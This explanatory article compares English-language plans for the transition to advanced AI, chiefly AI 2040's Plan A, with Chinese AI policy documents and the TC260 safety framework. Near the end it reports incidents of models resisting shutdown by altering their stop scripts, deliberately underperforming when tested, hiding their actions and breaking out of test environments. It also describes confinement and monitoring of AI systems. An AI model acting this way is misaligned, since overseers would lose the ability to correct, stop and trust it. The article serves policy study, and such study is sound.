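# Chinese and other non-Anglophone plans for the transition to advanced AI, and why there are so few

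## What is an end-to-end AI transition plan, and who has written one?

Plans for the transition to advanced AI are published proposals for how governments, companies and researchers should get from today's AI systems to a world with far more capable ones. The most detailed come from a few American and British institutions and are in English. Officials and scholars in China, Japan, South Korea, continental Europe, India, Latin America and Africa have published a great deal about governing AI, but much less that covers the whole transition. The size of this gap depends partly on what counts as a plan.

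### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues write that this could happen through slowly growing dependence on automation, through one person deliberately releasing a dangerous system, or by accident, when automated research advances faster than its safeguards. Compute is the chips and data centres used to train and run AI.

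Most of the English-language plans also rely on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own improvement by building better successors. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. People who find this plausible tend to want a plan in advance, since there would be little time to write one once the explosion began.

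### A six-part test

An end-to-end transition plan is a published proposal that runs from the present to a stated end state with superhuman AI, and says who does what in which order. To tell such plans apart from strategies and statements of principle, this reference uses a test of its own making; the field has no agreed one. A full plan has:

1. a stated end state
2. an account of how fast capabilities advance
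3. steps in a definite order
4. a method for keeping superhuman systems safe
5. named actors, and a way to make them comply
6. a fallback if a step fails

This reasoning is close to what the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) calls "scenario scrutiny". *AI 2040* asks anyone with an AI policy to write a detailed, believable story in which the policy succeeds. It argues that most proposals fail this test because writing the story reveals side effects and missing steps that the summary had hidden.

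The test is biased because it assumes that superhuman AI is coming and that someone should plan for it. A government that neither wants nor expects superintelligence will fail however sensible its policy is, so a low score means only that a text is not an end-to-end transition plan.

### Plan A, step by step

The fullest example is "AI 2040: Plan A", from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote Plan A as a story about what should happen instead, and they describe it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the story,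 while every other country behaves as it plausibly would, which includes cheating.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, and the plan delays it to 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Alexander says the group doesn't ask for fifty years partly because treaties break down. The last nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A government might also hide some of its chips, and the group calculates that a secret project of that size would need somewhat more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, until a university-sized computer was enough to train a dangerous AI and nobody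 could check who was doing it.

The steps begin in 2029. An American president proposes a joint regulatory regime and China accepts, partly because it shares the worry about losing control and partly because it is behind and would benefit from a deal that keeps the two countries level. Neither side trusts the other, so the deal starts with hardware. Only a few firms design advanced chips (NVIDIA in the US, Huawei in China) and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check. Chips already in use are harder to track, but most sit in data centres too big to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others; Astral Codex Ten gives the group's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of them. Both countries then move their chips into licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors may enter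 and monitor. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology is still one or two years from ready.

New training stops while all this is set up. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, puts the restart in January 2030, though the date could slip if the participants aren't yet confident that they can prevent theft of the models. The US and China then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, at the same rate and at the same time. Existing companies, including Anthropic and Alibaba, keep building the models, and customers everywhere can use them.

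In the mid-2030s the two governments pause AI development at around the level of the most brilliant humans. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, report that the economy still roughly doubles every year and that only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. A citizens' dividend replaces wages. In Alexander's account, it starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, in money adjusted for extreme deflation.

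Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that the AI systems are aligned, governments hand those systems the final say over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of the state. In his example, a president or a Chinese leader still runs day-to-day policy, but an aligned AI can refuse to launch nuclear missiles for someone attempting a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards in the story, but Alexander treats that timing as a plot convenience and would let the AI systems take until 2100 if they needed it.

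The safety method has two stages. During the pause, it relies mainly on confinement. The AI systems run in guarded data centres, where other AI systems and human staff monitor them, so that even a badly aligned one could do only limited harm. Researchers then use the confined systems to work on alignment, and trust them more as the results justify it. Nobody in the group expects confinement to hold a real superintelligence, which is why the plan is not to build one yet. Rodriguez and Cox note that the pause can go on indefinitely if alignment stays unsolved.

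That last provision is hard to reconcile with the plan's timeline, because every extra year before the handover gives a hidden project more time and the treaty more chances to collapse. Waiting carries little risk only after governments have handed over their most dangerous powers, and by then everything already depends on their having got alignment right. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

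Under the plan, there is no world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and inspections let the others check that it does. This is a serious answer to the problem of cheating by either China or the US. Getting the US to sign is a separate problem, and *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* says to expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies. The plan leaves that fight out of its story by assuming a wise America.

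In both versions, other countries have a small part and join after the US and China have settled the terms. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. He adds that even this isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. The agreement described in the interview has a slightly wider membership, eventually taking in every country with a major AI programme or a piece of the chip supply chain.

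The deal allows compute to pile up for years, so if it collapsed, the renewed race would run much faster than the original one. As a fallback, the plan has China build its new data centres in Canada and America build its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the rival's army. If the deal fails, each owner destroys its chips before the other side can seize them. Tom Davidson doubts that this solves the problem. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he argues that the stockpile adds little danger if disaster was nearly certain anyway, but adds a lot if the original risk was about 10% and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion altogether. One reader quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* could not see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason given was that their country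 is an easy target for the US.

Plan A has an answer under all six headings, though its answers on American compliance and on the fallback are thin. Reactions to it have been split. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found it so implausible that he struggled to know where to start. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, doubts that it would work as written, but told readers he had never seen a better concrete vision of a positive future. His praise probably carries more weight than praise from the authors' allies, because he would prefer a different plan.

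### The other plans, by strategy

Two schemes help sort the rest. In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh names five families of plans (dominance, relinquishment, immunization, standardization and coproduction) and asks what would have to be true for each to work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team describes four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI and rates the dangers of each. The schemes overlap a good deal.

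Dominance means that one country, in practice the United States, gets far enough ahead to set the rules. Parikh's model for it is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. The essay is now partly of historical interest, but later authors still define their positions against it. The hope is that a decisive lead, meaning an advantage in AI large enough to let its holder dictate terms to every rival, would also allow time for safety work. Parikh thinks this would work only if the lead is large or the AI is easy to control, and if the leader eventually shares the benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would never accept it. They argue that a giant government project in the American desert would be visible from space and open to attack, and that China would have strong reason to act before the project was finished.

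Relinquishment, the opposite strategy, means stopping AI development until it is safe to continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, have proposed an international agreement under which a coalition led by the US and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people kept the use of today's safe systems. Like Plan A, the agreement relies heavily on verification. The usual objection is that a halt wouldn't last. Plan A expresses some sympathy for this option, which it calls Plan S, but says that even a well-run version would probably break down within a decade or so. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the abilities that ought to trigger a halt, such as hacking, are the ones armies most want. A halt also falls short of an end-to-end plan because someone still has to say what happens when it ends, and MIRI's own team lists "not a complete strategy"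 among its drawbacks.

Under immunization, AI development continues, and governments and companies use AI to harden society against attack, for example through better cyberdefence and early warning of pandemics. Vitalik Buterin's 2023 proposal for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, is the standard reference. Parikh thinks the approach suits a world where power concentration is the main worry and defences improve faster than weapons. MIRI's team doubts the second condition, since biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

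Standardization lets several countries build advanced AI side by side under common, enforced rules. Parikh's shorthand for this is an International Atomic Energy Agency (the UN's nuclear inspectorate) for AI, together with parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*. That paper fits only loosely, because Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage. Any state that races for superintelligence must expect its rivals to disable the project, covertly or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argue that it already exists between the great powers. They also want governments to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and to build up domestic chip-making. *Superintelligence Strategy* aims for a stalemate that may postpone superintelligence, which is worth having, but it gives no dated sequence of steps. MIRI's team also worries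 that such a standoff is stable only while each side can see into the other's projects and could damage them.

Under coproduction, rivals would build the technology together. A commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a joint US–China laboratory that would train one base model and then tune two versions of it, each to fit one country's politics and values. The two governments would also divide the compute for running the models about equally, because a copy of the best model is of little use to a country with a ten-thousandth of its rival's chips. This is the only proposal in this group that builds Chinese values into the system's design. It stops well short of superintelligence, presenting the lab as a way out of the race but leaving open what the lab should eventually build.

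MIRI's risk ratings can be set beside these families, with the caution that the team doing the rating favours a halt.

| Parikh's family | Nearest MIRI scenario | Example | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | US National Project | *Situational Awareness* | High | Low | High | High |
| Relinquishment | Off Switch and Halt | Scher and colleagues | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
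| Immunization | Light-Touch | Buterin's d/acc | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Standardization | Threat of Sabotage (in part) | Hendrycks and colleagues | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Coproduction | None | LawAI | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

Plan A spans more than one row because it starts with a short relinquishment, moves to standardization, and has a fallback based on the logic of sabotage. Parikh expects this kind of mixing and gives the example of a pause that leads to common standards.

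Of these, only Plan A offers something under every part of the test, and the MIRI agreement probably comes next. Larsen makes a similar claim for his own work. He lists half a dozen rival proposals, including *Situational Awareness* and the White House's AI Action Plan, and says that nobody has worked any of them through as a scenario in nearly as much depth. He is an interested party, but MIRI's team had complained a year earlier that existing accounts were often vague and that the world needed "detailed plans that might actually work". End-to-end plans are therefore rare in English too, and most of those that exist share premises about a race between two countries. Any explanation of why other languages have so few has to start from how few there are in English.

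### What "Anglophone" means

The word could refer to the language of a text, to the institution behind it, or to its intellectual ancestry, by which is meant the authors and arguments it grew out of. These often come apart. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* is a set of scenarios from a think tank in Brussels. Its authors wrote in English and had been in contact with the AI 2027 team, so by language it is Anglophone, by institution it is European, and by ancestry it is something of both. One of its scenarios, in which AI hits technical limits and Europe does well out of smaller local models, would look out of place in most of the plans from Berkeley. (The Centre for Future Generations offers its scenarios as an exercise in foresight and doesn't recommend any of them, so they would not pass the six-part test in any case.)

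Here an Anglophone plan is one that its authors wrote first in English while based at an institution in an English-speaking country, mainly the US or the UK. What influenced the plan doesn't count, because influence is open to dispute, whereas a reader can quickly check a text's language and its authors' employer. The authors' nationality doesn't count either. This matters because, as Hendrycks and colleagues remark, Chinese nationals would necessarily make up a large fraction of the top researchers on any American superintelligence project.

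Some papers are hard to classify under this definition. English is an official language in India and Kenya, and much of their policy writing appears in it first, so a paper from Bengaluru or Nairobi might count as Anglophone if the definition is taken literally. It counts here as Indian or Kenyan, because the comparison is about where a proposal comes from and whose situation it addresses. But such a paper may share every assumption of the Californian ones, and counting it as a separate tradition would then make the world's thinking look more varied than it is. The same problem arises with a Chinese scholar at a Beijing university who writes for an English-language journal, and with an official Chinese text that most foreigners know only in translation.

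## Is the Chinese state planning for superintelligence or for wide use of AI?

Judging by what the government has published, the Chinese state is planning mostly for wide use of AI. China's two main current documents on AI contain adoption targets and a long list of industries, and neither makes superintelligence a goal. AGI comes up in a clause of twelve characters that translators render in two different ways. Foreign analysts have drawn very different conclusions about Beijing's intentions from this evidence. Knowing how Chinese planning works helps in judging between them.

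### How a Chinese plan becomes a programme

China's current five-year plan, the 15th, sets the country's direction through 2030. Its outline became public in October 2025, when the Communist Party's Central Committee issued its recommendations. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated them into English as *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*. The government submitted a draft plan to the legislature on 5 March 2026 and released the final text later that month.

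A five-year plan is unlikely to contain much detail. Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, calls this one "long on aspirations and short on specifics" in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford-hosted collection of expert comments on the plan. In the same collection, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that five-year plans turned into high-level guidance long ago.

Ministries and provinces supply the specifics. Under the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, officials are to choose 1,000 benchmark enterprises for other firms to learn from. An energy programme, also translated by CSET, sets goals for 2027. The government of Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, issued its AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, on 31 July 2026. The plan repeats the national target of over 90% adoption of AI devices and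 agents by 2030 and adds a local target of core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan.

Local officials take such targets seriously, sometimes too seriously. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes in the DigiChina forum how local governments rushed to build data centres to meet their targets, often without checking whether there was enough power or demand. Companies respond more to financial incentives. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management points to a finance ministry proposal that would give domestic products a 20% discount when officials compare bids, and to energy subsidies that have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres running Chinese chips. In Sun's account, the state makes following its priorities the cheapest option for companies rather than ordering them to build particular models.

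An aim with a numerical target and a ministry responsible for it is therefore a better guide to what will happen than an aim with neither.

### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

The policy dates back to the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, which aimed to make China a global AI leader by 2030, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*. Whether AGI was part of that aim is disputed. Johnson (2025) thinks it was. His article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, quotes a passage on "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and another on AI with strong powers of generalisation.

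This evidence is weak. The first phrase could equally mean general-purpose mathematical models for AI, and generalisation is an ordinary technical aim, since researchers want a system to work on data that wasn't in its training set. Later in the same article, Johnson writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI, even though the phrase he quotes contains the Chinese term for it.

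AI Plus, the programme for spreading AI through the economy, government and daily life, is much more definite. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025. The English version, CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), gives these targets:

| By | Adoption of smart devices and AI agents | Wider aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Over 70% | AI deeply integrated with six fields |
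| 2030 | Over 90% | The "intelligent economy" a major source of growth |
| 2035 | No figure | A new stage of intelligent economy and smart society |

The six fields are science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. They cover crop breeding, care for the elderly, carbon markets, public tenders and many other things. The document also includes some frontier research, such as new model architectures and very large computing clusters, and the State Council wants young researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories". But the Chinese original, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (State Council, 2025), never uses the term for AGI.

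The adoption targets are also easier to meet than they look. The State Council doesn't say what total the percentages are based on, and it counts AI phones, connected cars, home appliances and wearables as smart devices. China could probably pass 90% without AI more capable than it had in 2025.

On the six-part test for an end-to-end transition plan, AI Plus does well on the parts that suit a planning bureaucracy. It has an end state, dated steps and a named coordinator, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning ministry. However, its end state doesn't include superhuman AI, so the plan has no method for keeping such AI safe and no fallback. The risks the State Council lists are opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms. It also tells officials to assess the threat to employment and steer innovation towards work that creates more jobs. Plan A describes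 a very different society at almost the same date, in which few Americans still have paid work.

### Twelve characters in the Five-Year Plan

AI got far more attention in the 15th Five-Year Plan than in the one before. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions, against six in the plan of 2021. The clause that has caused the argument comes in the section on models and algorithms, at the end of a sentence encouraging work on AI agents, robots and similar technologies:

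探索通用人工智能发展路径
(*tansuo tongyong rengong zhineng fazhan lujing*)

Xinhua, the state news agency, translates this as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" in its English report on the draft, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Triolo reads it the same way. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose AI".

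The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* covers both AGI in the English sense and AI that isn't built for one particular job. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", but *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose".

If "AGI" is the right translation, the Chinese state has endorsed research towards human-level AI in one of its most important planning documents, and people in Washington who believe there is an AI race can cite it. The translation "general-purpose AI" would mean that the planners want more versatile versions of the AI China already has.

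The next sentence in the Chinese text published by Xinhua supports Costigan's reading. In it, the planners want *tongyong* large models and industry-specific ones to develop side by side, and there the word clearly means general-purpose. Other Chinese writers use the full term this way too. In June 2024, China Electronics News (2024), a trade newspaper, wrote that AI had already entered the stage of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, represented by large models. If the writer had meant human-level AI, it would have been very strange to mention its arrival only in passing in an article on industrial policy.

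But officials don't usually explore paths to something they already have, and by March 2026 China had plenty of general-purpose models. The city of Beijing also used similar wording in 2023, when it issued measures on "exploring new paths toward AGI", in Johnson's translation. Those paths were embodied systems, such as robots, and systems modelled on the brain. The national plan mentions embodied AI immediately before the disputed clause, and its list of frontier science projects includes a brain-inspired system of general intelligence.

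So "AGI" is probably the better translation here, as long as it means only AI more general than anything available in 2026. The text doesn't say whether or when such AI would outperform people.

*Tansuo* ("explore") is a cautious verb in this plan. The planners also use it for introducing spring and autumn school holidays. By contrast, they call for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in chips and basic software, and for AI Plus to be implemented in full. When they write about seizing the commanding heights in AI, they mean its industrial applications. Even the very large computing clusters that a push for AGI would need are still at the feasibility-study stage.

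The clause has no date, budget or responsible ministry. Costigan points out that the government's 2026 work report, which sets tasks for a single year, doesn't mention AGI. She concludes that officials consider AGI worth pursuing over several years but are not making the country's future depend on its arrival.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Johnson was already calling AGI a top-priority project before the Five-Year Plan came out. He thinks Beijing has two strategies that support each other. Wide use of AI brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives the state its own general intelligence, which no foreign government can withhold.

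His best evidence is local. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which aims to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. The city's 2023 measures added shared compute, open training data and ways of evaluating AGI. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme covering five branches of AGI research, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. All of these came before the national clause, and they show that parts of the Chinese state have funded work on general intelligence for years.

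Johnson's case is weaker at the national level. In a 2018 speech to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, Xi Jinping told scientists to venture into AI's uncharted zones, and in April 2025 he told the same body that China must seize the opportunity and win the advantage. Johnson interprets both speeches as referring to AGI, though he concedes that Xi didn't use the term in 2018. He also cites a June 2025 ministry meeting at which officials discussed "general large models" and industry-specific ones, but *tongyong* again means "general-purpose" here. He claims that AI Plus made AGI a national benchmark, based on its references to AI agents and foundation models, but it doesn't use the term AGI.

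Johnson's prediction of more prescriptive targets for compute, model capability and the use of agents can now be checked, at least roughly. Chongqing's plan has a target for agents, but the AI chapters of the Five-Year Plan set no target for model capability and only call for a system to evaluate models.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, take the opposite view. In September 2025 they wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They report that most influential policy advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The leadership hadn't made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. When Chinese models came close to the best Western ones in 2024, the government responded by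 pushing harder for adoption. They think the real race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's point about targets has held up, because a clause about exploring paths does not set a target. Their point about advisers is harder to assess, because they don't name the advisers in the essay and AI has advanced so much since September 2025 that some of the advisers may have changed their minds.

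In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Kyle Chan asks what China is racing for, and describes contests in efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Chinese companies get more out of each chip by activating only part of a model at a time, or by storing its numbers less precisely. They give away most of their leading models, and downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have overtaken downloads of American ones. They also sell cars, phones and robots with AI built in. Chan accepts that copying from American models may explain some of the Chinese models' performance, but doubts that it explains most of it.

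Chan himself says that this is partly a matter of necessity rather than choice. Chinese companies have less money and far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, four of which have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. A company that can't buy a giant cluster will naturally talk about efficiency, and might talk differently if it could get the chips.

One episode does suggest that the government is making a choice. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chip industry. A government rushing to reach AGI would presumably have imported as many as it could. But a government that wanted AGI and expected a long contest might also limit imports, because domestic chips would matter more than a year or two of extra speed. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against a rush to AGI than against any ambition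 to reach it.

Published documents can't rule out a secret project either. But one would need a large number of the chips China is short of, and the argument that a huge American project would be visible from space applies equally to a Chinese one.

Some of this dispute is about the word "race". Chorzempa finds plenty of competitive language in the Five-Year Plan, including military metaphors and a call to "win the strategic initiative", and he sees a close parallel with the American AI Action Plan. China is obviously in a race if that means any contest for advantage in AI, but the public evidence is mostly against the idea that the state is spending heavily to reach AGI first. Johnson has shown that Chinese governments at several levels do support AGI research, but as one part of a much larger programme. How this affects the Anglophone plans depends on how much they rely on Beijing wanting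 AGI, and how soon.

There is little sign of change since mid-2026, though the evidence is only one city's plan and one trade newspaper article. Chongqing's plan focuses on making the city a centre for applying AI. An August article in China Electronics News (2026) argued that global competition had shifted from the technical performance of models to whole industrial ecosystems, and that applications should lead. It also acknowledged that China was still behind in some technologies and didn't have enough compute.

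### What the heads of Chinese laboratories want

Some Chinese AI developers talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI "a certainty" and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. The investment firm Shanda recruited a Tsinghua University professor to run an AGI venture that would compete with DeepSeek, according to Johnson.

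Chan treats Wu and Liang as exceptions in an industry that spends less time on AGI than Silicon Valley does. They are important exceptions because they run two of China's leading developers. But Johnson goes too far when he takes Wu's statement as a sign of what the Party-state believes, since a company can have an aim that its government merely tolerates. Costigan seems closer to the truth in saying that companies know they may discuss AGI, but also know that officials don't want it to become the country's only approach to AI.

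Companies follow the state where there is money to be made, and often move before it does. Zhipu, another model developer, adapted its models to Chinese chips before the Five-Year Plan was final because, as Sun explains, public-sector contracts more or less required it. Alibaba wants to build superintelligence, and it also wants its Qwen models to become the Android of the AI era, running in other companies' products. For now, the second aim fits AI Plus very well, and the government does not need to take a position on the first. If a Chinese company came close to superintelligence, the government would have to take one quickly, and neither AI Plus nor the Five-Year Plan sets out what would happen then.

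### Development, and the fear of falling behind

The State Council opens AI Plus by saying that AI will drive "revolutionary leaps for productive forces" and transform the relations of production. In Marxist theory, productive forces are the tools, skills and labour with which a society makes things, and the relations of production cover who owns them and who works for whom. Marxists regard a change in both as about the largest a society can undergo. So Chinese leaders expect AI to transform society, but as a technology of production that people use rather than as a new kind of agent that might take over.

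The 2035 goal of AI Plus supports a broader one, to have "basically" achieved socialist modernisation by that year. In its proposal for the Five-Year Plan, the Central Committee worried about lagging rural areas, pressure on jobs and incomes, and a changing population. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add the need to move away from an economy built on cheap exports. AI is supposed to help with all of these, which may explain why a technology strategy document has so much about childcare and farm machinery.

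In this view, being backward is itself a danger. Officials seldom say so directly about AI. The closest example is a March 2026 commentary on gov.cn, the central government's website, which describes modernisation as China's rise from "a country ravaged by poverty and foreign aggression". That history links weakness with invasion, so a country that falls behind in technology risks more than slower growth. Xi made a related point in his 2018 speech when he called AI a strategic resource for leaping ahead in development.

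This gives Chinese leaders a reason of their own to be wary of any proposal to slow AI down. Many Anglophone authors see going too fast as the main danger, and later benefits as the drawback of delay. Leaders who remember backwardness as the cause of a national disaster will see delay as a danger too, and will want to know who would be ahead when the slowdown began. China's limits on H200 imports show that its government can accept slower progress when it expects to become less dependent on foreigners. It would find it much harder to accept a joint slowdown that left China permanently behind or still reliant on American chips.

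## What does China mean by safe and controllable AI?

AI Plus focuses on spreading AI and says little about what could go wrong. Chinese officials address those risks mainly in technical standards, and lately in trade rules. Their stated aim is to keep AI *anquan kekong*, or "safe and controllable", and both Chinese words have broader meanings than their English equivalents.

### Two elastic words

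Safety and security are "generally the same word in Mandarin", *anquan* (Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). TC260, the national standards committee behind the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), works on "cybersecurity", and the framework covers "AI safety". The Chinese on the title page uses *anquan* for both. A regulator can therefore list hallucinations, stolen models, forbidden political content and help with making a bioweapon under the single heading of *anquan*, using the word in its ordinary sense.

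*Kekong*, "controllable", can mean that people can stop or correct an AI system, that the Party can, or that no foreigner can switch the system off. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a fear in Beijing that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that ministries, banks and the army want to hold a model's weights themselves because a foreign supplier could withdraw its service at any time. TC260 counts other countries' export controls among the safety risks of AI, since they can cut off chips and software.

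The opposite of *kekong* is *shikong*, loss of control, and its meaning varies just as much. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on AI, biomedical and solar technologies. In an interview, the commerce ministry's spokesperson gave the risk of technology getting out of control (*shikong*) as one reason for all three. Solar panels can't act on their own, so here the word must mean technology reaching the wrong hands. But the spokesperson also justified the AI controls with a line about keeping AI "always under human control", which appears verbatim in Framework 3.0 under a principle about AI agents that misbehave. The measures an official proposes against *shikong* are usually a better guide to the danger they have in mind than the word itself.

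### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260's framework is the fullest official account of what Chinese regulators think can go wrong with AI. The committee published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and has released a new version every September since, during the government's annual cybersecurity week. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, guides the work. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the contributors to version 3.0 included the CAC's technical centre, research institutes and companies. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0. The framework is probably closer to a consensus among the people regulators consult than to an order from the leadership.

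Version 1.0 had two formal classes of risk, inherent and application, and put loss of control in the second. Since version 2.0, TC260 has used three:

- **Inherent risks** are faults in the technology, such as hallucination, bias and poisoned training data.
- **Application risks** come from use and misuse, from deepfakes to cyberattacks.
- **Derivative risks** are wider effects on society. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists lost jobs, the electricity that data centres use, and students who lose their creativity. AI that escapes human control is in this class too.

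In version 2.0 the committee added a five-level scale for grading risks. According to Sheehan and Singer, the grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. They find the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects each industry's regulators to adapt it.

The passages on loss of control have changed most. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, compares the first two versions. In 2024, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources and copies itself on its own, becomes self-aware, seeks power, and ends up competing with humans for control. In 2025 it added that a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come first. It also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", and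 suggested that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. For nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, its main remedy was to keep sensitive material out of the training data.

By 2026 the committee could cite actual incidents. A box in version 3.0 describes models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the script meant to stop them. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of isolated test environments into real external systems. TC260 lists this behaviour as an inherent risk, alongside hallucination, which makes it an engineering fault for developers to find and fix now. These incidents also cast doubt on the remedies in version 2.0, since one-click control is of little use if the model can disable it.

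In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement. It wants people to watch whether the technology's pace and direction will exceed human foresight and control. This is a cautious description of the intelligence explosion discussed in Anglophone plans. The principles include laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and TC260 also wants research into shared rules for catastrophic risks. But the principles still make innovation the "first priority" and set no level of capability at which development should stop.

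### From framework to rule

The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI risk guidance from America's standards institute, NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Some evidence supports this. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards it would need, and rules on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

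A standard for emergencies followed on 22 September 2025. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, the standard sets out how organisations should classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. It doesn't explicitly cover the risks of frontier models, so organisations would presumably handle an incident involving a model that resists shutdown with a procedure designed for more ordinary failures.

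In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The agencies name "operational loss of control" as a risk and say users should keep final authority over an agent's decisions.

Testing is less advanced. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of assessment: companies test themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's technical centre, says in the same report that China still lacks regular expert testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

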